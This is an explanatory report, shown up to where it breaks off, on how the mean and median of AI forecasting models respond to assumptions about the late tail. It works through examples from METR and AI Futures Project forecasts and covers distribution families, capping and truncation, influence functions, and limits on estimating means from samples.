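# Sensitivity of mean outputs to tail assumptions in AI forecasting models

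## What do the mean and median of an AI forecast measure?

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, research staff and the pace of software progress into an estimate of, for example, when AI will be able to do a certain kind of work, how much faster research will then go, or how much damage AI might cause. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, most models produce a distribution, which is a range of possible answers with a probability for each. Headlines usually report a single number from this distribution, either the mean or the median. The mean, also called the expected value, is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. The median is the value with half the probability below it and half above.

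In many AI forecasts, most of the probability lies close together and a little lies very far out, so the mean and median can be decades apart. Some argue that headlines should give medians, because a mean can depend on remote values that no available evidence can check. Others argue that these values deserve attention because decisions depend on them. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planning around any single number, including a median, is a mistake.

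### How a model turns guesses into a distribution

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, small enough to follow in full. Thomas Kwa built it at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to estimate when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. One parameter is the share of that work AI had automated by January 2026, which Kwa puts between 25% and 50%. Another is the efficiency gain needed to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which ranges from 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The equations form a feedback loop in which AI takes over more tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, and software improves faster, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

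Kwa calls the input values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. Each input has a triangular distribution, a curve that rises in a straight line from the lowest value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to the highest value. Values outside that range have zero probability. The triangular distribution is a distribution family, a type of curve that a forecaster fits to a few known points. Other families include the lognormal, Weibull and log-logistic.

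A computer then runs the model many times. In each run, it draws one random value for each input, steps the equations forward in time and records the date when automation passes 99%. The recorded dates form the output distribution. A model that works this way is called a Monte Carlo model. The median date in Kwa's model is around 2032.

Running a simulation more times does not improve the guesses that go into it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to the method from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarizing. Formulation sets the model and a distribution for every input. These mathematically determine the output distribution, which the computer only approximates. The larger model that Kwa set out to simplify has 33 parameters by his count. The AI Futures Project, which built it, writes in *AI Futures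 Model* (2025) that data support only some of the values and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

### Five arrival dates

Suppose a model ran five times and gave arrival dates of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2039 and 2101. Counted from 2026, those are 2, 4, 6, 13 and 75 years. The mean is (2 + 4 + 6 + 13 + 75) / 5 = 20 years, which is 2046. The median is the middle value, 2032. Four runs gave dates at least 7 years before the mean, and the fifth gave a date 55 years after it. If the last run had given 2201 instead of 2101, the mean would have been 2066 and the median still 2032.

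The median depends only on the ranks of the values, according to the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while the mean depends on the size of every value. A distribution is skewed if it stretches further to one side, and skew pulls the mean towards that side. The tails are the parts of a distribution far from its centre. In a distribution of forecast dates, the early tail is short because the forecast event cannot happen before today, but the late tail has no natural end.

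Quantiles, or percentiles, describe the spread of a forecast. The 90th percentile is the value with 90% of the probability below it, and the median is the 50th percentile. Ord gives a personal forecast for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. The forecast's median is 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. So the 10th percentile is about 9 years before the median, and the 90th is about 88 years after it.

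A tail is heavy if its probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially, so very large values strongly affect the mean. NIST drew 10,000 random numbers from several curves. For a lognormal curve, where the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, the sample mean was 1.677 and the median 0.989. The Cauchy curve is symmetric around zero but has far heavier tails. Its sample median was −0.016, but its sample mean was 3.70 because the draws included values near −29,000 and 89,000. Collecting more draws does not make the average more accurate, because the Cauchy curve has no mean. OIML notes that one can still state an interval between two quantiles.

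Readers of AI forecasts often mistake two other numbers for the median. One is the mode, the single most likely value, and the other is the model's output when every input is set to its own median. Several newspapers reported a change in the AI Futures Project's forecast by comparing an old modal year with the newer model's output at median inputs, which are different quantities. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains the difference and warns that the output at median inputs can be far from the median of the Monte Carlo runs. For example, suppose a capability needs two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of coming within five years. At median inputs, both breakthroughs arrive in year five, and so does the capability. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only one in four, so the median of the runs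 is later.

### Dates, magnitudes and probabilities

How much a tail can do to a mean depends on what the forecast is about.

A forecast date can't be earlier than the present, but it can be arbitrarily late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an early survey in which experts named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. These are people's answers rather than simulated futures, but the arithmetic is the same. In a group of 100, one person who picks 5000 instead of 2100 raises the mean by 29 years without changing the median.

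Means of magnitudes, such as speed-ups, computing power, economic growth or financial losses, are usually more sensitive to the tails, because magnitudes grow by multiplication and can range over several factors of ten. Most runs of the METR model put the gain in AI efficiency by 2035 between 1,000-fold and 10,000,000-fold. Five imaginary runs across that range might give 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 1,000,000 and 10,000,000. Their median is 100,000 and their mean is about 2.2 million, of which the top run contributes 2 million. Kwa's list of observations, further down the same note, puts the upper end at 100 million. Raising the top run to that figure increases the mean to about 20 million and leaves the median at 100,000.

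Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far one extreme answer can move their mean, but they can still be skewed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If one respondent had switched from 0% to 100%, the mean would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

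A forecaster can turn a magnitude into a probability by setting a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert estimate was 62%. The answer is well-behaved partly because the size of the worst cases doesn't affect it. A disaster that costs $100 billion counts the same as one that costs a thousand times more.

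### Truncation, capping and censoring

Forecasters often end a distribution at some limit, and how they end it changes the mean. If the limit for the five dates used earlier is 2056, thirty years out, only the 2101 run lies beyond it.

Truncation discards that run and rescales the remaining probability to 100%, so each of the other four runs has a weight of 25% instead of 20%. Capping keeps the run but records it as 2056. Censoring means the forecaster knows only that the run falls after 2056, just as a table entry of "after 2050" gives no exact year.

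| Treatment of the 2101 run | Years from 2026 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2, 4, 6, 13, 75 | 2046 | 2032 |
| Truncate at 2056 | 2, 4, 6, 13 | early 2032 | 2031 |
| Cap at 2056 | 2, 4, 6, 13, 30 | 2037 | 2032 |
| Censor at 2056 | 2, 4, 6, 13, more than 30 | unknown, later than 2037 | 2032 |

Truncation is the only one of these treatments that shifts the median, because it removes a run from the count.

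Survival times are censored in every trial that ends before all the patients have died, so medical statisticians often report a capped mean, which they call the restricted mean. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of min(*T*, *t*\*), where *T* is the time to the event and *t*\* is the cap, and insist that a report state which cap it used. (Trial papers sometimes call this capping truncation, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures.) The choice of cap affects the result. In the list, moving the cap from 2056 to 2076 raises the capped mean from 2037 to 2041. In general, each year added to the cap raises the mean by a fraction of a year equal to the probability that still lies beyond the cap, which is one fifth here.

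### Events that may never happen

Suppose that in the fifth run something such as a war or a permanent ban means the capability never arrives, so the list has four dates and one "never". Statisticians face the same problem when they study diseases that never recur in some patients. Dobler and Musta (2023), in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations*, give such patients an event time of infinity. Under that convention the mean arrival date is infinite, and if we instead say the fifth run has no date, the mean is undefined.

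Even a small probability of never makes the mean infinite. With a 1% chance of never, each century added to the cap raises the capped mean by at least one year, and the cap can be raised without limit. If the mean date for an AI milestone is finite, either the forecaster gives "never" a probability of exactly zero or the number is the mean of something other than the full forecast.

When some runs never reach the event, the reported figure is usually the mean of the runs that do. This is a legitimate quantity, but it differs from the mean over all runs, and it can move earlier when the forecaster becomes more sceptical about AI. The original five dates had a mean of 2046. If the 2101 run becomes "never", the mean of the other four is early 2032, fourteen years earlier.

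Capping gives a finite mean without excluding anyone, but the result depends heavily on the cap. Dobler and Musta illustrate this with two imaginary treatments. Treatment A cures 20% of patients, and the rest survive for 24 months on average. Treatment B cures nobody, but its patients survive for 60 months on average. With a cap at 120 months, A's mean is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 120 = 43.2 months, which is 16.8 months worse than B's. With a cap at 240 months, A's mean is 67.2 months, which is 7.2 months better than B's. Which of two AI forecasts has the later mean could likewise depend on the cap. Dobler and Musta recommend reporting the probability that the event never happens separately from the mean among the remaining cases.

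Some models exclude the possibility that the AI they forecast never arrives. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict that AI will outperform human researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it down. The METR model has no input for a deliberate slowdown, so its distribution of dates assumes that none occurs.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to runs that never arrive. In a list of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2039 and "never", the median is 2032, and it would still be 2032 if the 2039 run also became "never". A median date exists as long as the probability of "never" is below one half, but it is later than the median among the runs that arrive. If the probability of "never" is *p*, the overall median is the date by which a share 0.5 / (1 − *p*) of the arriving runs have arrived.

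In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this agreement occurs before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The remaining 20% combines "after 2100" and "never". These answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057 by linear interpolation, about seven years later than the conditional median. (Combining a panel's median answers to separate questions is also approximate.) With *p* at 20%, the overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the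 conditional distribution. With *p* at 40%, it would be the 83rd, well into the late tail.

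## How far can the mean move while the median stays put?

Eli Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project published on 30 December 2025, gives enough numbers to work this out. An Automated Coder is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Lifland adjusted the output of the group's model by judgement and gave a 10th percentile of 2027.5, a median of 2032.5 and a 90th percentile of 2085, or 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026.

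Lifland's December forecast is out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. The December numbers still work as an example because the calculation requires only a median and a distant 90th percentile. Lifland published no mean, and the curves and means below are this report's own calculations.

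Half of the probability falls in the first 6.5 years, and the next 40% covers 52.5 years. The AI Futures Project told a reader that computing power and research staff grow more slowly later in the projection, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

### Three curves through the same two points

A median and a 90th percentile do not determine a mean. The forecaster also has to specify how probability is distributed between and beyond those points, usually by choosing a distribution family. The Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic families each have two adjustable parameters, so any of them can exactly match a median of 6.5 years and a 90th percentile of 59 years.

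Each curve is fitted to a median of 6.5 and a 90th percentile of 59. In the lognormal, the log of the time is normally distributed and its 90th percentile is 1.2816 standard deviations above its mean, so σ = ln(59/6.5) / 1.2816 = 1.721. In the log-logistic, the odds that the event has happened by time t are (t/α)^β. The odds are 1 to 1 at the median and 9 to 1 at the 90th percentile, so β = ln 9 / ln(59/6.5) = 0.996. For the Weibull, the same two percentiles give k = ln(ln 10 / ln 2) / ln(59/6.5) = 0.544.

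| Curve | Probability that the wait exceeds t years | Fitted values | Formula for the mean | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | exp(−(t/λ)^k) | k = 0.544, λ = 12.7 | λ Γ(1 + 1/k) | 22.1 years |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | μ = ln 6.5, σ = 1.721 | exp(μ + σ²/2) | 28.6 years |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/α)^β) | α = 6.5, β = 0.996 | α(π/β) / sin(π/β) if β > 1, otherwise infinite | infinite |

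(Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.)

Depending on the curve, the mean date is early 2048, mid-2054 or nonexistent, while the median is always 2032.5. Lifland's two numbers are not enough to choose between the curves.

The mean is infinite because the log-logistic curve falls so slowly. When the shape β is near 1, the probability that the wait exceeds t years shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t for large t. The mean is the sum of those probabilities over all future years, and a sum of terms like 1/t grows without limit. The sum is finite only if β is above 1, which means the 90th percentile must be less than nine times the median. Here that threshold is 58.5 years, or mid-2084, and Lifland's 90th percentile of 2085 is just past it. If Lifland had written 2084 instead, the mean would be about 1,660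 years.

Nearly all of the difference between the three means comes from the latest 10% of outcomes, which fall after 2085. Dates up to 2085 contribute 9.8 years to the Weibull mean, 9.4 to the lognormal and 9.2 to the log-logistic. Dates after 2085 contribute 12.2 years to the Weibull mean, 19.2 to the lognormal and an infinite amount to the log-logistic. For a lognormal curve, the share of the mean from beyond the 90th percentile is Φ(σ − 1.2816), or 67% here. The average wait within the lognormal's latest 10% is about 190 years, and its last 1% contributes 7.8 of the mean's 28.6 years.

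The curves separate quickly beyond the 90th percentile. Their 99th percentiles are 211 years for the Weibull, 356 for the lognormal and 655 for the log-logistic. One run in a thousand takes longer than 444 years on the Weibull curve and 6,670 on the log-logistic. It is hard to see what knowledge about AI could help anyone choose between those two figures. The AI Futures Project follows a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has, and writes that it "wouldn't dream of" confidently extrapolating its main benchmark trend for thirty years. Yet two thirds of the lognormal mean comes from waits of 59 years or more.

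The fitted curves all put Lifland's 10th percentile too early. The published value is 1.5 years, but the lognormal and log-logistic curves give 0.7 and the Weibull gives 0.2. Letting each curve start at a later date adds a third adjustable parameter, which is enough to fit all the published points. The means then become 23 years for the Weibull and 31 for the lognormal, and the log-logistic mean is still infinite. The poor fit at the early end therefore explains little of the spread between the means.

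A more serious objection is that the median stays fixed only because we fitted the curves to it. If we had fitted them to the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, the median wait would be 9.4 years on the lognormal and log-logistic curves and 14.1 on the Weibull. The means would be 24 years for the Weibull, 26 for the lognormal and 50 for the log-logistic. So when a forecaster has not stated the median directly, it can also depend on the choice of curve family, though the means still differ much more.

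Lifland set the 90th percentile by judgement, raising it from the model's 2062 to 2085. With the 90th percentile left at 2062 and the same median of 2032.5, the mean would have been 13.8 years for the Weibull, 15.9 for the lognormal and 24.9 for the log-logistic. Raising the percentile to 2085 nearly doubles the lognormal mean and makes the log-logistic mean infinite.

### Where the forecaster puts the limit

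A limit makes every mean finite. Since each extra year of cap adds the probability still beyond it, the capped mean is the sum of those probabilities from now to the cap. If we round the log-logistic shape from 0.996 to 1, which moves the 90th percentile by only half a year, the probability of waiting longer than t years is 6.5 / (6.5 + t). Adding that up from 0 to a cap H years away gives

capped mean = 6.5 × ln(1 + H/6.5).

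Once H is large, the mean grows with the logarithm of the cap, so it rises slowly but without limit. Multiplying the cap by ten adds about 15 years. The table gives all means in years from the start of 2026, and the last column is for a log-logistic curve that is truncated instead of capped.

| Limit | Weibull, capped | Lognormal, capped | Log-logistic, capped | Log-logistic, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
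| 2100 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3000 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 32.6 | 26.3 |
| A million years away | 22.1 | 28.6 | 77.6 | 71.1 |
| None | 22.1 | 28.6 | infinite | infinite |

With a cap at 2100, the means of the three curves are within eight months of each other. Their order also reverses, and the log-logistic curve, whose uncapped mean is infinite, has the lowest capped mean. The differences between the uncapped means come from dates after 2100. A forecaster who cares only about this century can therefore report a capped mean that hardly depends on which curve they use.

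Two model builders with identical beliefs about everything before 2100 would report log-logistic means 16 years apart if one stopped the simulation at 2100 and the other at 3000. If neither mentions the cutoff, a reader will probably think they disagree about AI.

Truncation lowers the mean more than capping does. The log-logistic curve has 8% of its probability beyond 2100. Truncating that 8% instead of capping it lowers the mean from 16.4 years to 11.3 and the median from 6.5 years to 5.5. As the limit moves later, less probability lies beyond it, but that probability is multiplied by a longer wait, so for this curve the gap between the two means grows towards 6.5 years.

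Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong, uses techniques similar to both methods. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes trimmed means, which drop a fixed share of the most extreme values, and Winsorized means, which replace those values with the nearest one kept. The cutoff for these means is set by a share of the data rather than a date. Dropping the latest tenth of each fitted curve gives means between 10.2 and 10.9 years, and moving that tenth to the 90th percentile gives means between 15.1 and 15.7. Hampel notes that engineers who test how long components last have long used a one-sided Winsorized mean because they have to stop the test before the last component fails.

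A cap can also reflect a belief that late arrivals will not happen, whereas the 2100 cap in the table only sets where the average stops counting. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave each simulation a maximum time between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. A random draw set that maximum at two years, five years, ten years or infinity. The model ignores the automation of chip design and production, which Halstead thought would make gaps of five years or more quite unlikely.

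### Moving one percent of the probability

Changing the family alters the whole late tail, but a much smaller change can have a similar effect. For example, we can keep the lognormal curve but move 1% of its probability, taken proportionally from all dates, to 1,000 years from now (the year 3026). The mean then rises by 9.7 years, to 0.99 × 28.6 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 38.3 years. The median moves to the old curve's 50.5th percentile (0.5/0.99), because the remaining 99% of the curve has to supply half of the total probability. The new median is 6.64 years, 52 days later than before.

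If the same 1% is placed at 10,000 years instead of 1,000, it adds almost 100 years to the mean, and at a million years it adds 10,000. The median moves by 52 days each time, because how far the probability lies beyond the median doesn't affect it.

Forecasters rarely state beliefs of this kind more precisely than to the nearest percentage point. In the same AI Futures Project post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts alongside Lifland, gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. A reader can't tell whether Kokotajlo would have objected to 5% or 7%. If that one percentage point represented a scenario in which AGI takes a thousand years, adding or removing it would shift the mean by about a decade.

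Upper percentiles are more sensitive to the tail than the median but less sensitive than the mean. Putting 1% of the probability at 1,000 years raises the 90th percentile from 59 years to 64.7, and putting that 1% at a million years instead would raise it no further. A problem in *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the general rule. If a share t of the probability goes to a point far above the level-p quantile, the new level-p quantile is the old curve's quantile at level p/(1 − t). Setting p to one half gives the rule for the overall median when an event may never happen.

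### The influence function and the breakdown point

Hampel introduced a general measure of this sensitivity in 1968, the influence curve, which statisticians now usually call the influence function. Write F for the original distribution and T for the summary, such as the mean or the median. Mix in a small share ε of probability at a single point x, see how much T changes, divide by ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

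influence of x = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + ε at x) − T(F)] / ε.

The influence of a value x on the mean is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. Its influence on the median is 1 / (2 × the density at the median) for any x above the median and the negative of that for any x below. *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* works through both cases for the standard bell curve, where the influence on the mean is x and the influence on the median never exceeds about 1.25 in either direction.

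On the fitted lognormal curve, the density at the median is 0.0357 per year, so the median's influence is 14 years. One percent of that is 0.14 years, or 51 days, close to the 52 days found directly. For the mean, the influence of a point at 1,000 years is 1,000 − 28.6 = 971 years, and 1% of that is the 9.7 years found above. For small changes, the influence function therefore approximates the shift in the mean or median as the share of probability moved multiplied by the influence of the point it moves to.

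The rule also shows that the mean moves less than the median for any stray probability between about 15 and 43 years out. For example, a stray 1% at 30 years, or 2056, moves the lognormal mean by five days and the median by more than seven weeks. The median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, and it moves further when there is little probability near the centre. Hampel makes the related point that rounding and grouping can cause "slight inconveniences" for the median.

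The gross-error sensitivity of a statistic is the largest influence a single point can have on it, in either direction. For the lognormal example, it is infinite for the mean and 14 years for the median. For a mean capped at 2100, it is 57 years, because any date after 2100 counts as 74 years away and the capped mean is 16.7 years. Placing one percent of the probability anywhere after 2100 can therefore raise the capped mean by at most seven months.

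Stray probability beyond 2100 has no effect on the truncated mean, because truncation discards it, but a stray 1% at 2099 raises the truncated log-logistic mean by eight months. Hampel criticizes the same abrupt change in rules for rejecting outliers, which fully accept an observation up to a certain distance and fully reject it just beyond.

Influence functions deal with small amounts of stray probability. For large amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, the share of wrong values needed to push an estimate to any value. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. Peter Huber's contamination model, which Loh (2023) describes in *Robust statistics*, explains why. In this model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the intended distribution and a share ε from any distribution at all. The mean of the mixture includes ε times the mean of the second distribution, which has no limit, so any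 ε above zero is enough to push the mixture's mean to any value.

The median has a breakdown point of one half. *M-estimates and robust location estimates (2003)*, from a course at MIT, follows Huber's 1981 textbook in proving this for the median and a wider class of estimates. It also explains why no sensible estimate of a distribution's centre can do better. If half of the values come from one curve and half from another far away, there is no way to tell from the data which half is the contamination. Similarly, the 90th percentile has a breakdown point of 10% against stray late dates. In the lognormal example, the 90th percentile is about 335 years when 9% of the probability is in the far future, and it has no limit when 10% is.

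However, the median can move a long way without breaking down in the technical sense. If 40% of the probability went to the far future, the lognormal median would be 34 years, or 2060, which would be a serious problem for anyone who had planned around 2032.

Hampel also describes the mean as "nowhere continuous" on the space of probability distributions. For any distribution with a mean, moving an arbitrarily small share of the probability can make the mean arbitrarily large or undefined. In the lognormal example, moving one millionth of the probability to a billion years adds 1,000 years to the mean and about seven minutes to the median.

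Hampel developed his theory for data with mistakes in them, such as misplaced decimal points, copying errors, or a measurement from the wrong population, so it doesn't show that the mean is a bad statistic in general. One of his examples is a set of ten measurements comparing how much two drugs prolonged sleep, in which one value, 4.6 hours, is far from the others. The mean is 1.58 hours and the median is 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean is 1.24. If 4.6 was a mistake, the median is closer than the mean to what the experimenters wanted to know.

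A simulated run that reaches the milestone in 1,000 years follows correctly from the model's assumptions, so it is not a blunder in that sense, and if those assumptions are right it belongs in the average. Hampel says that robust methods do not apply when a quantity really does vary widely, as incomes do, and the aim is to estimate its expected value. In such cases Hampel would allow a suitable parametric model, or truncation "if permitted", and otherwise sees no remedy except to take great care over the tails and "hope and pray". A forecaster can use the influence function to see that the mean depends on what happens in the year 3026, but whether it should depend on that is a question about the forecast's purpose.

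### What more runs can fix

A Monte Carlo model also has simulation error, because it uses a finite number of runs. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The fitted lognormal curve has a standard deviation of 122 years, so the mean has a standard error of about 1.2 years at 10,000 runs and about 0.12 years at a million. The median's standard error is its influence, 14 years, divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is about seven weeks at 10,000 runs and five days at a million.

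Assumption error is the gap between the model's distribution and the one the forecaster should have used, and more runs do not reduce it. The Weibull and lognormal means differ by 6.5 years. About 350 runs bring the lognormal mean's standard error down to that size. After a million runs from each curve, each estimate would be within a few weeks of its curve's exact mean, but the two would still be about 6.5 years apart. An average that stays stable over many runs can give false comfort, because it is still the mean of one particular curve.

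For the log-logistic curve, as for the Cauchy curve, the average never settles on a value as runs are added; *M-estimates and robust location estimates* cites the general theorem. With the shape rounded to 1, each tenfold increase in runs raises a typical average by about 15 years, as much as a tenfold higher cap adds to the capped mean. More runs reach further into the late tail, much as a later cap does. Someone who stopped after 10,000 runs would get an ordinary-looking average of several decades and could not tell from it that the result depended on when they stopped. The median of those runs would lie within a few weeks of 2032.5.

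## Why can't evidence settle the shape of the tail?

Extra simulation runs only repeat the forecaster's assumptions, while observations of the world add new information. With enough observations, forecasters can estimate the median well, but no finite sample is enough to estimate the mean reliably unless they first assume something about the tail.

### What a sample can miss

A 95% confidence interval for a mean is a range, calculated from data, that contains the true mean in at least 95% of samples. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no such interval can be both useful and valid for every distribution with a finite mean. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists the theorem's three mild conditions on the set of candidate distributions: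 each has a finite mean, every number is the mean of at least one of them, and a mixture of any two is also in the set.

The proof uses contamination, as in Huber's model. Moving one millionth of the probability in the lognormal curve fitted to Lifland's forecast to a point 100 million years away raises the mean from 28.6 to 128.6 years. Yet 99% of samples of 10,000 draws from the new curve include no value from that point, since 0.999999 to the power 10,000 is 0.99. No method can distinguish those samples from samples of the original curve. A valid 95% interval for the mean has to contain 128.6 years in 95% of samples from the new curve, so it also contains 128.6 in at least 94% of samples from the original. Moving the distant point to 10 billion years forces the interval to contain about 10,000 years as well, and moving it further raises that value without limit.

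*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. Moving a share ε = (y − μ)/(y′ − μ) of the probability to a distant point y′ shifts the mean from μ to y. The probability that n draws distinguish the two distributions is at most nε. An interval with confidence level 1 − α therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε, even when the true mean is μ. As y′ moves further out, ε shrinks towards zero, so the interval contains any given number with probability at least 1 − α, and its expected length is infinite.

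Tests fail for the same reason. A test that rejects a correct value of the mean at most 5% of the time also rejects an incorrect value at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

Ruling out a one-in-a-million chance of waiting 100 million years requires knowledge from outside the sample, even if nobody believes in that chance. Small samples can also miss much less extreme possibilities. The stray 1% at 1,000 years raises the lognormal mean by almost a decade, but 61% of samples of 50 don't include it.

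The theorem also assumes that the analyst doesn't know the distribution. A modeller who has specified a lognormal can calculate its mean from a formula. A large simulation's code also determines its distribution, but a rare combination of inputs may produce a million-year run that never appears in 10,000 runs.

Because waiting times can't be negative, data alone can show that the mean wait is long, but not that it is short. A draw from a non-negative distribution has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more times the mean (Markov's inequality). A single observed wait of 60 years therefore lets an analyst say with 95% confidence that the mean is more than 3 years. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for larger samples that assume only that values are non-negative and have a mean, and allow the variance to be infinite. Chen's notes concern upper limits on the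 mean, and no useful one exists.

### What an added assumption buys

The theorem no longer applies if we assume a known range. If every outcome lies between a and b, an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality extends (b − a) × √(ln(2/α) / 2n) on either side of the sample mean. With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is 1.36% of the range. The same data could therefore give a margin of one year if waits can't go past 2100, 13 years if the latest possible date is the year 3000, and about 13,600 years if it is a million years away.

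*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's interval is often wider than it needs to be. Better methods use the spread of the data. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that one of them is close to the best possible in large samples, but that method still requires the bounds. *Can we have it all?* (2025) allows unbounded outcomes and instead restricts their moments, which are averages of powers such as the square or the fourth power. But high moments depend on extreme values even more than the mean does, so by the same contamination argument, the data can't confirm such a restriction.

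Most analysts use approximate intervals and assume that the sample is large enough. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) quotes a rule of thumb from simulations that the sample size should be at least (5.66 × skewness)² to keep the true coverage of a standard 95% interval above 94%. The fitted lognormal has a skewness of about 91, so the rule requires about 270,000 observations. An analyst who did not know the curve would have to estimate the skewness from the sample, and would underestimate it if the sample missed the tail.

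### Why the median is easier

Six independent draws from any continuous distribution are enough to give a 95% interval for its median. Each draw has an even chance of falling above the median, so all six fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The range from the smallest draw to the largest therefore contains the median about 97% of the time. With 10,000 draws sorted by size, the range from the 4,902nd to the 5,099th contains it 95% of the time. For the fitted lognormal, this range typically runs from 6.2 to 6.8 years.

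The same reasoning works for other percentiles. *Nonparametric theory: scale and location parameters* shows that confidence bounds for a percentile come from the ordered data, and shows how far into the tail a sample reaches. To be 95% confident that the largest observation lies above the 90th percentile, an analyst needs 29 observations. The 99th percentile requires 299 and the 99.9th requires 2,995. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) cites a related result that, in large samples, the usual inference for a quantile behaves the same way however thick the tail is.

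An AI milestone differs from every earlier invention in its funding, its difficulty and much else, and a forecaster may want the median wait given those features. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when features vary continuously, so that no two cases share them exactly, a distribution-free interval for this conditional median must be wide enough to contain the next outcome itself with the same probability. The interval from ordered data is for the median of a whole class of cases, so a forecaster who uses it must judge that the new case belongs to that class.

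### When the late outcomes are hidden

So far, every draw has been a complete observation. When the late ones are censored, even infinitely many observations do not determine the mean.

Suppose that 10% of the probability lies after 2100, that nothing is known about how it is spread there, and that the other 90% is known exactly and has an average wait of 12 years from 2026. The median is then known too, because it is the 55.6th percentile (0.5/0.9) of the earlier part. The mean is at least 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 74 = 18.2 years, reached if all the late arrivals come immediately after 2100. It has no upper limit unless we assume a latest possible date. The mean is at most 108 years if that date is the year 3000, and at most about 100,000 years if it is a million years away.

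The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a general approach to such problems. An analyst reports the full range of answers that fit the data, then shows how much each further assumption narrows it. Here the width of the range for the mean equals the hidden share times the number of years from 2100 to the assumed limit. More observations that stop in 2100 would not narrow it.

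Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis (2026), in *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian*, study a harder version of the problem, in which an unknown rule hides up to a share ε of the probability, anywhere in the distribution, and the analyst sees draws only from the rest. If the distribution has a finite standard deviation, this can shift the mean by at most twice the standard deviation times √ε. For any distribution with the fitted lognormal's standard deviation of 122 years, hiding 1% can therefore shift the mean by at most 24 years. Removing the latest 1% of the lognormal itself lowers its mean by 7.6 years. Wang and colleagues prove that when the difference between two hypotheses about the mean is small compared with the shift that hiding can cause, no test can tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

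Their limit depends on knowing the standard deviation, which the hidden part can also distort. They avoid this problem for distributions whose centre is also the median along every direction, with plenty of probability nearby. That helps with symmetric distributions but does little for a forecast whose mean and median are decades apart.

### How much data separates two kinds of tail?

Risk managers at banks find it hard to identify the type of tail from the part that is visible, even though they have far more data on this question than AI forecasters do. The main distinction is between exponential-type tails, where the probability falls by a constant factor with each further step, and power-law tails, where it falls by a constant factor each time the distance doubles.

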